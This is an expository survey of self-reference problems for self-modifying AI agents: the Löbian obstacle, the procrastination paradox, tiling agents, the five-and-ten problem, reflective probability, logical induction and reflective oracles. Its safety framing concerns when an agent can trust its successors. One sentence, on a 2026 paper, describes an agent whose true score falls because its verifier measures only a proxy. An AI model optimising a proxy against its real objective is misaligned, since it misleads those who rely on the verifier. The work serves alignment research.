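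The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, has the same problem. It is a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is better than not rewriting. Fallenstein and Soares find a further difficulty. If the machine doesn't rewrite itself, it continues as a Gödel machine by default. To prove that a rewrite is strictly better than this default, it would have to rule out that its own theory is inconsistent, because an inconsistent verifier could accept any proposal and might happen to accept the best one.

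### The procrastination paradox

An agent might try to build trust into its standard for acceptable actions. Let φ(x) express that action x achieves the goal. The free-variable form of the diagonal lemma gives a formula ψ for which T proves

ψ(x) ↔ φ(x) ∨ □ψ(x).

An action x is then acceptable, written ψ(x), if it achieves the goal or if T proves that it is acceptable. The second condition makes □ψ(x) → ψ(x) trivial to prove, where □ means "T proves". By Löb's theorem, T proves ψ(x) for every x, so every action is acceptable.

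Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent that makes the same mistake with a button. Its goal is to press the button at some point, no matter when. At each step it either presses the button or does nothing, and if it does nothing, it faces the same choice at the next step. The agent reasons that at the next step it will either press the button or have found an argument that it will press it eventually. Either way it will press the button, so it doesn't need to do so now. It reasons the same way at every later step, so it never presses the button.

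Let P be "the agent presses the button at the next step", and suppose, as an idealization, that the agent does nothing exactly when T proves that it will press the button later. Because all the steps are alike, T proves P ↔ ¬□P, where □P means that T proves P. This makes P a Gödel sentence. If T is ZFC, and ZFC is consistent, T doesn't prove P, so the agent presses the button immediately. If T contains its own soundness schema, T also proves □P → P. T can then combine the two results to prove P, so the agent does nothing forever.

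Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way the procrastination paradox is solved in ZFC. An agent that can't prove its successor will act has to act now. Any way around the obstacle must let the agent trust its successors enough to approve good ones, but not so much that it leaves everything to them.

### Partial solutions and their costs

The simplest repair gives each generation a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the soundness schema for Tₙ. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, much as PrudentBot used PA+1 to reason about proofs in PA. All these theories are consistent if ZFC is consistent with the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, a kind of very large infinite number. But after seven rewrites the agent is left with T₀ and can't approve another, and starting with a higher number only postpones this.

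An endless sequence of theories, in which each Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is sound, would never run out of theories. The button example shows the problem with this approach. Suppose agent n uses Tₙ and presses the button unless Tₙ proves that a later agent will press it.

1. Tₙ proves that agent n + 1 either presses the button or has a proof in Tₙ₊₁ that a later agent will.
2. Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is sound, so it proves that a later agent presses the button in either case.
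3. Agent n finds this proof and does nothing.

This holds for every n, so no agent ever presses the button. Every theory in the sequence proves that some agent will, so each proves a falsehood, even though the theories may be consistent. Fallenstein and Soares report that Yudkowsky used a formal version of the button argument in 2013 against one attempt to avoid the obstacle.

Benja Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of theories that prove only truths. Each theory Tₙ proves the soundness of Tₙ₊₁ only for statements of the form "for every number m, ψ(k, m)", where a computation can decide each case. In a computable environment, "up to time m, the AI does not destroy the world" is a suitable ψ. "The agent will press the button at some time" doesn't have the required form, because it is a claim about some time rather than every time. An agent with these theories can approve an unlimited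 series of rewrites, but only for a restricted class of goals.

The class is larger than it first seems, because it includes some comparisons of total future reward. Fallenstein and Soares weight each future reward so that the weights have a finite sum. Rewards after time m can then change the total by at most the sum of the remaining weights. This lets them restate "this action earns at least as much as the default" as a claim about all finite stretches of time, which has the required form.

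Parametric polymorphism, also Fallenstein's idea, uses the same theory for every generation. The theory contains an extra constant κ, which stands for an unspecified natural number. Its added axioms state that if κ > 0 and the theory proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) holds. The reduction by one keeps Löb's theorem from applying. The theory can be shown true for every value of κ by induction. When κ is 0, the added axioms state nothing. When κ is n + 1, they state that the theory's theorems are true when κ is n, which follows if the theory itself is true when κ is n.

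Suppose an agent's goal is to stay safe for κ steps, and its successor acts only on proofs that the successor will stay safe for κ steps. The agent loses a step when it relies on the successor's proofs, so it can conclude only that the successor will stay safe for κ − 1 steps. The agent's own safe step brings the total to κ, so it can approve the successor, and the successor can approve the next generation in the same way. An outside observer can infer that the agents will stay safe forever, because the theorems hold for every κ, but the agents can't infer this themselves because they lose a step each time they rely on a proof. For a goal G that doesn't mention κ, the loss accumulates. If the successor proves G, its parent can infer G only if κ > 0, the parent's parent only if κ > 1, and so on.

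James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) gets an agent to accept a copy of itself by changing what the agent has to prove. A program must answer whether it would like some chocolate and whether it accepts a given program Y as its successor. Every program in every chain of successors should take the chocolate. If "good" simply means this, a program that accepts exactly the provably good successors can't prove itself good. It would need □good(Y) → good(Y) for every Y, including a Y that refuses chocolate. Payor therefore defines "good" differently:

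good(X) ↔ X takes the chocolate, and □good(Y) for every Y that X accepts.

The program still accepts Y exactly when □good(Y). To prove itself good, it now needs only the tautology □good(Y) → □good(Y). This definition uses "and" where the failed criterion ψ used "or", so a program that refuses chocolate never counts as good.

The new definition moves the problem of soundness outside the theory. Someone still has to assume that the theory's proofs are correct to conclude that the whole chain will take the chocolate. The program also rejects some harmless successors, such as one that accepts Y on finding a proof that good(Y) is provable, because the theory can't in general derive □good(Y) from □□good(Y). Payor calls the method brittle and says a LessWrong contributor had proposed the idea 13 years earlier.

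### The five-and-ten problem

Proofs about its own behavior can mislead an agent even if it never builds a successor. Suppose that an agent knows its own source code and has to choose between $5 and $10. Let A be the amount it chooses and U the amount it receives. The agent looks for a proof of what each choice would earn, and takes the option with the higher figure. Suppose that it begins by searching for a proof of this sentence, S:

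(A = 5 → U = 5) ∧ (A = 10 → U = 0).

If it finds one, it takes the $5. PA then proves each of these lines:

1. □S → A = 5, by the agent's code.
2. A = 5 → S, because U is then 5, and "A = 10" is false, which makes the second conditional true.
3. □S → S, from 1 and 2.
4. S, from 3 by Löb's theorem.

The agent therefore finds a proof of S and takes the $5. PA hasn't proved anything false, since the agent doesn't take the $10 and a conditional in logic is true whenever its first part is false. The agent's mistake is to treat "A = 10 → U = 0" as a prediction of what it would get if it took the $10.

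An extra rule at the start of the program prevents this by making the agent take the $10 if PA proves that it won't. If PA proved A ≠ 10, the agent would take the $10 and A ≠ 10 would be false, so no such proof exists if PA proves only truths. S then has no proof either, because PA proves A = 10 → U = 10 and could combine this with S to derive A ≠ 10. But to follow the rule, the agent must know whether a proof of any length exists, and no program can decide this in general.

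### Is the obstacle an artefact of formal proofs?

People make plans for their future selves without proving that their own reasoning is sound. This suggests that the trouble comes from choosing to model agents as proof-based. Fallenstein and Soares concede that an agent can't realistically reason about its environment in formal logic. But they argue that logic suits reasoning about source code, and that a self-improving AI will probably use it whenever it needs very high confidence in a successor's code.

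The button argument requires only trust in a successor's reasoning, not formal proofs. Paul Christiano and colleagues designed a system that uses probabilities to avoid the Löbian obstacle, but the procrastination paradox arises there in almost the same form. This is good evidence that too much trust is dangerous outside logic as well. It's weaker evidence about the Löbian obstacle, which is a lack of trust, because the button argument doesn't show that an agent without proofs would trust its successor too little.

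In his post introducing the 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky concedes that first-order logic is a poor fit for most environments outside a computer chip. He says the purpose of proof is to keep each self-modification from adding its own independent risk, not to provide absolute safety. Even small risks of this kind accumulate. If every rewrite has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, an agent has only about a 37% chance of getting through a million rewrites without one.

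A commenter on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* writes that it is "neither obvious nor certain" that work on the Löb problem brings safe AI closer, since whoever can build such an AI may solve the problem as a side effect. The commenter still defends the work because crisp problems are rare and researchers can check whether a proof succeeds.

### Tiling for agents that maximize expected utility

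*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) replaces proofs with expected utility. It starts from Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Its agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. A UDT agent chooses the response it would have committed to before making its current observation.

For example, suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that sees heads and considers only its present situation refuses to pay. But before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average, so the agent would have had a reason to rewrite itself to pay. A UDT agent has no such reason because it already pays.

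One version of the theory, UDT 1.1, selects a complete policy at once, with a response to every possible observation. Demski and colleagues show that it tiles if a policy's value depends only on its outward behavior. Any self-modifying policy then has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same way without modifying itself. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes all its decisions in a single calculation, so no decision has to rely on a later one.

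UDT 1.0 selects each response separately, without knowing the others. This satisfies the Vingean principle, but the agent may fail to coordinate with itself. In one example, an agent chooses twice between a red and a green button, and the experimenter erases its memory of the first choice before telling it that this is the second try. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and otherwise nothing. If it thinks that its other choice is probably red, it chooses red, so it would have a reason to rewrite itself. To exclude such cases, the main theorem for UDT 1.0 makes five assumptions:

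| Assumption | Content |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | A self-modifying action fixes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and that response isn't itself a self-modification. |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | Modifying a response is worth the same as only appearing to modify it, given that the agent would respond that way anyway. |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | The agent expects at least the value of the best pair of responses if it leaves one of them to its own search for the best pair. |
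| Action Coordination | The agent is certain that its best response to one observation also belongs to the best pair. |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it will choose whichever action maximizes expected utility. |

Given these assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Fine-Grained Fairness implies that a self-modification is worth the same as some pair of responses, so it is worth no more than the best pair. Faith in Joint Argmax implies that the agent expects to do at least as well by leaving the second response to its own search for the best pair. The last two assumptions imply that this search gives the response the agent would choose anyway. The agent therefore loses nothing by leaving itself unmodified, though the theorem allows it to be indifferent between modifying itself and not.

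Demski and colleagues call their results sketches and consider Faith in Joint Argmax too strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. Much like the soundness schema for proof-based agents, the assumption lets the agent rely on later reasoning it hasn't carried out. The theorem shows what kind of self-trust is sufficient, but not how a realistic agent could acquire it. UDT also needs a prior, and in *coherent care* Demski counts this as a real drawback, because it's unclear which mathematical truths the prior should include.

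*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens the problematic assumption by allowing an error ε. The error enters the proof once and doesn't grow, so the agent prefers self-modification by at most ε. If the agent learns over many rounds, its average preference for self-modification tends to zero under further conditions. But even one round in which the agent prefers to modify itself may be too many if the modification is irreversible, and the average can tend to zero with infinitely many such rounds if they become rare enough.

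Demski's research agenda, *Seeking Collaborators*, also acknowledges that researchers could completely solve tiling for such agents and still learn little about when humans can trust an AI. More recent work on self-improvement often takes the Löbian obstacle as given. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) uses fixed points to study self-improvement that must pass a verifier. It also describes how an agent's true score can fall even if its goals don't change, because the verifier measures only a proxy for the real objective.

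## Does reasoning with probabilities avoid the paradoxes of self-reference?

Probabilities seem to offer a way out, because a system that can neither prove nor refute a sentence can still give it a probability in between. But the diagonal lemma applies to probabilities too. Let P(φ) be the probability that a system gives to φ, and suppose that the system's own language has a term P(⌜φ⌝) for this number. The lemma then gives a sentence G with

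G ↔ P(⌜G⌝) < 1.

Suppose the system knows its own probabilities exactly, so it is certain of every true statement about them. If P(G) is below 1, the system is certain of this and therefore certain of G, so P(G) is 1. If P(G) is 1, the system is certain of this too and therefore certain that G is false, so P(G) is 0. Both cases are contradictory, so no system has exact self-knowledge of this kind.

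Even the principle that anything with probability 1 is certain to have probability 1 can lead to a contradiction when it is assumed as an axiom. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) adds this axiom to a theory that gives probability 1 to whatever it proves. Let G be a sentence that the theory proves equivalent to "G has probability below 1". Suppose, within the theory, that G has probability 1. By the axiom, the statement "G has probability 1" also has probability 1. That statement is equivalent to ¬G, so ¬G has probability 1 and G can't. The theory has now proved that G has probability below 1, and so has proved G. It must therefore give G probability 1, which is a contradiction. The argument relies on the principle being an axiom of the theory, so it doesn't rule out that the principle could be true of some system.

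### Self-knowledge within any margin of error

In 2013, Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász found a slightly weaker requirement that a system can meet. Their paper, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, first requires P to be coherent. This means that there is some way of weighting the models of a theory, the structures in which its axioms hold, so that P(φ) is the total weight of the models in which φ holds. Their reflection principle then states that for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

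a < P(φ) < b ⟹ P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

The system is certain of every open interval around its own probability, however narrow, but it need not be certain of the exact value. The LessWrong post *Walkthrough of Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* works out the result for a general liar sentence, G ↔ P(⌜G⌝) < p, where p is above 0 and at most 1:

1. If P(G) < p, choose a rational b between them. The system is certain that P(⌜G⌝) < b, so it is certain of G. Then P(G) = 1, which isn't below p.
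2. If P(G) > p, choose a rational a between them. The system is certain that P(⌜G⌝) > a, so it is certain of ¬G. Then P(G) = 0, which isn't above p.
3. So P(G) = p.

Step 3 doesn't lead to a contradiction, because every open interval around p includes numbers both below and above p. Since G is equivalent to P(⌜G⌝) < p, the system assigns probability p to the claim that its probability for G is below p by an amount smaller than any positive rational number. This claim is false. When p is 1, for example, the system is certain that its probability for G is slightly less than 1, but that probability is actually 1.

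MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. An older remedy for the liar paradox leaves some sentences neither true nor false. MIRI objected that this remedy also leaves too many useful sentences undefined. *How to express selfreferential probability* adapts the remedy to probabilities, using Saul Kripke's theory of truth. For some sentences, it establishes only that the probability is between 0 and 1, inclusive.

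To prove that a suitable P exists, Christiano and colleagues use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. The theorem concerns a rule f that assigns a non-empty convex set f(x) to each point x of a compact convex set. If the graph of f is closed, some point x belongs to its own set f(x). The proof applies this to probability functions:

1. The points are the coherent functions that give the theory's axioms probability 1. They form a compact convex set.
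2. For each function P, let f(P) contain every function Q that is certain of all the correct intervals for P. That is, Q gives probability 1 to "a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b" whenever a < P(φ) < b.
3. f(P) isn't empty, because the axioms don't mention the new symbol and so leave it free to stand for any function, including P. It is convex, because a mixture of functions that are certain of a sentence is also certain of it.
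4. The graph is closed. Suppose that Pₙ tends to P, Qₙ tends to Q, and each Qₙ belongs to f(Pₙ). If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, so does Pₙ(φ) for all large n. Each such Qₙ is therefore certain of the interval, and so is Q.
5. By Kakutani's theorem, some P belongs to f(P), so it satisfies the reflection principle.

Step 4 would fail for exact values, because Pₙ(φ) can approach a number without ever equalling it.

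The system can't be certain that it satisfies its own reflection principle, because that certainty would lead to a contradiction. The Alignment Forum post *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that the system can't even give a positive probability to being coherent and satisfying a version of the principle stated in its own language. Fallenstein and Soares note that the system is also subject to the procrastination paradox.

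Kakutani's theorem gives no way to compute P. In *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, Sam Eisenstat and a co-author define a reflective P that a machine could compute with a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that answers whether any given program stops. The machine first searches for a proof that P does not have some particular finite pattern of values. If it finds one, it gives P that pattern. A consistent theory therefore contains no such proof, and the set f(P) in step 3 isn't empty even though P now has a fixed definition. The trick is the same as making an agent take the $10 if PA proves that it won't. The drawback is that the theory can prove very little about P.

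### Prices for paradoxical sentences

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) constructs an algorithm that an ordinary computer can run. The algorithm revises its probabilities every day while a slower process lists theorems. The probabilities are prices in a market where a share in a sentence φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, and Pₙ(φ) is the price on day n. The algorithm is a logical inductor if no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

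For any rational p between 0 and 1, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence χₙ for each day n with

χₙ ↔ Pₙ(⌜χₙ⌝) < p.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that Pₙ(χₙ) converges to p. The reason is that a trader could exploit any other behavior. Let p be 0.8 and let ε be a small positive number:

1. If the price of χₙ on day n is below 0.8 − ε, then χₙ is true. A trader who buys a share for less than 80 cents will receive $1.
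2. If the price is above 0.8 + ε, then χₙ is false. A trader who sells a share for more than 80 cents will owe nothing.
3. Computing the price on day n settles the bet. The trader can wait for this before betting again, and so never risks more than a fixed sum.
4. If the price were outside this range on infinitely many days, the trader's profits would grow without limit. This is impossible for a logical inductor, so from some day on the price stays within ε of 0.8. The same holds for every ε.

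Each χₙ is still either true or false, so a share priced at almost exactly 80 cents is always either a bargain or worthless. Traders can't exploit this because the amount they buy or sell must change continuously with the price, so they can't switch abruptly from buying to selling at 80 cents. To any efficient trader, the price looks 80% likely to be just below the threshold.

Continuity also makes it possible to find the prices. For a given trader, Garrabrant and colleagues define an adjustment that raises each sentence's price by the number of shares the trader would buy, or lowers it by the number the trader would sell, and keeps the result between 0 and 1. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At these prices, the trader buys only shares priced at $1 and sells only shares priced at $0, so it can't make a profit. The algorithm searches for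 rational prices close enough to these to limit the trader's profit on day n to 2⁻ⁿ dollars, which adds up to at most $1 over all days. It needs to do this for only one trader, which combines the strategies of all the efficient ones.

A logical inductor learns its own prices with margins of error that shrink towards zero, where Christiano and colleagues' system has infinitely small ones. It also learns to trust its later probabilities. Roughly, the self-trust theorem states that

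P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p.

For example, a logical inductor's current probability for φ, conditional on its later considering φ more than 95% likely, is at least about 95%, even if its unconditional probability for φ is low.

The exact theorem replaces "P_later(φ) > p" with a weight that rises continuously from 0 to 1 near p, because the theorem would be false with a sharp cutoff. For example, let φ be the sentence "my later probability for φ will be below 0.5". If the later probability is at least 0.5, φ is false, so a logical inductor gives φ a probability near 0 conditional on that. But it gives φ a probability of roughly 0.5 conditional only on the later probability being extremely close to 0.5. The inductor can therefore trust its later self in general while still expecting to do better than its later self on paradoxical sentences.

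The theorem applies to sequences of sentences that a program can generate efficiently, and its error vanishes only in the limit, so it guarantees nothing about a particular sentence on a particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the known bounds on the speed of convergence as poor. A logical inductor's trust in PA is also limited. For any computable function f, a logical inductor over PA learns to expect, on day n, that no PA proof of up to f(n) symbols reaches a contradiction. But its probability for "PA is consistent" converges to a number strictly between 0 and 1. The algorithm also doesn't choose actions, so its self-trust doesn't provide the trust in later decisions that Demski, Hsia and Rapoport had to assume.

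### Oracles that answer at random

In *Reflective Oracles* (2015), Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano study programs that can query an oracle about each other's behavior. Given a program M and a number p, a reflective oracle returns 1 if M outputs 1 with probability above p, and 0 if that probability is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. Unlike a halting oracle, it can answer questions about programs that consult it.

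A program can use quining to ask the oracle about itself and output the opposite:

M = 1 − O(M, 0.5).

Let q be the probability that the oracle returns 1, so M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q is below 0.5, M outputs 1 with probability above 0.5, and the oracle must return 1 every time. If q is above 0.5, the oracle must return 0 every time. Both cases contradict the assumed value of q, so q is 0.5. M then outputs 1 with probability 0.5, the value at which the oracle may answer at random. For a general threshold p, the same argument shows that M outputs 1 with probability p. Fallenstein and colleagues again use Kakutani's theorem to prove that a single oracle can meet these conditions for all programs at once.

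Random answers at the threshold also produce Nash equilibria. Suppose that each player i chooses action 0 or 1 and has utilities between 0 and 1. Let uᵢ(a) be the player's expected utility from action a, given how the other programs behave. Fallenstein and colleagues define a program Eᵢ that outputs 1 with probability

(uᵢ(1) − uᵢ(0) + 1)/2,

and the player takes the action O(Eᵢ, 0.5). This probability is above 0.5 exactly when action 1 is better, so the oracle returns the better action and may randomize only if the two are equally good. Each player therefore gives positive probability only to best responses, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, every Nash equilibrium of the game corresponds to some reflective oracle.

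In Matching Pennies, for example, one player wins if both choose the same side of a coin, and the other wins if they differ. If the first player chose heads more than half the time, the second would always choose tails. The first would then always choose tails too, which is a contradiction. Both players therefore choose heads with probability 0.5, and all the randomness comes from the oracle. Unlike two FairBots, these players defect in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, because each compares its own actions while holding the other's behavior fixed.

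The procrastination paradox also affects reflective oracles. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* describes an endless line of agents, each of which must press a button if the probability that a later agent will press it is below 1, and otherwise may press it or not. Let bᵢ be the probability, according to the oracle, that agent i or a later one presses. If bᵢ were below 1, then bᵢ₊₁ would be too, so agent i would have to press and bᵢ would be 1, a contradiction. Every bᵢ is therefore 1, so no agent has to press, and the oracle can satisfy all its conditions even if no agent ever does.

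A commenter objected that the paradox needs an infinite line of agents, and that in a finite universe some agent would have to press. A respondent agreed that infinity is the problem and suggested utilities on which sufficiently late actions have little effect. As the respondent also pointed out, this has the odd consequence that, for some finite time t, a wonderful civilization that lasts until t and then dies would have to be almost as good as one that lasts forever.

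### Players that learn

The players in Fallenstein and colleagues' work know the game and each other's programs. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to players that have to learn. A Bayesian player can learn to predict its opponents if its prior gives positive probability to the strategies they use. If the opponents are Bayesian too, the prior has to include best responses to beliefs about strategies in that same prior. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer's grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains such best responses. The class of computable strategies isn't enough, because the best response to a prior over all of them is generally not computable.

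Wyeth and colleagues use the strategies that a program can compute with a reflective oracle. This class contains every computable strategy and the best responses, because the oracle can answer questions about programs that consult it. When the players know the game and repeat it forever, they converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy. When the players don't know the game, Wyeth and colleagues prove convergence for those that use Thompson sampling. Such a player picks a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. An earlier version from 2016 covered unknown games but didn't correctly solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem.

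The strategies are limit-computable, meaning that a program can approximate them ever more closely but can't in general compute how close it has come. The players also have to share one oracle, which in effect selects the equilibrium for them. Wyeth and colleagues use the same methods to construct an agent that has consistent beliefs about its own future actions and acts on these predictions instead of planning.

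*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) applies reflective oracles to agents that predict a world containing themselves and other agents. Some of the programs these agents consider may run forever without an output, so the probabilities of outputting 0 and 1 can add up to less than 1. The oracle assigns the missing probability to one output or divides it between them. An agent can find the resulting probability of either output by binary search, asking the oracle whether it is above 1/2, then whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the first answer, and so on.

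### Exactness, finite-time guarantees and computability

All three approaches give essentially the same answer to a liar sentence with threshold p, but at different costs:

| Approach | Response to the liar | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic reflection | Probability p | The system can't know its exact probabilities, and no program computes them. |
| Logical induction | Prices that converge to p | The guarantees hold only in the limit. |
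| Reflective oracles | Output 1 with probability p | Some answers are random, and no program computes the oracle. |

No program can compute a fully coherent P over PA. As *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* explains, one could run such a program on any sentence until its approximation ruled out either 0 or 1. Every theorem has probability 1 and every refutable sentence has probability 0, so this procedure would separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no program can do. A logical inductor is computable because its probabilities become coherent only in the limit. The other two approaches' guarantees hold from the start, but a program can at best approximate their probabilities without knowing the error.

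A P that gave probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic could not even be defined in arithmetic, whether or not it was reflective. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) proves this for a framework due to Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir. If such a P could be defined in arithmetic, the formula "φ has probability 1" would define arithmetical truth, contradicting Tarski's theorem.
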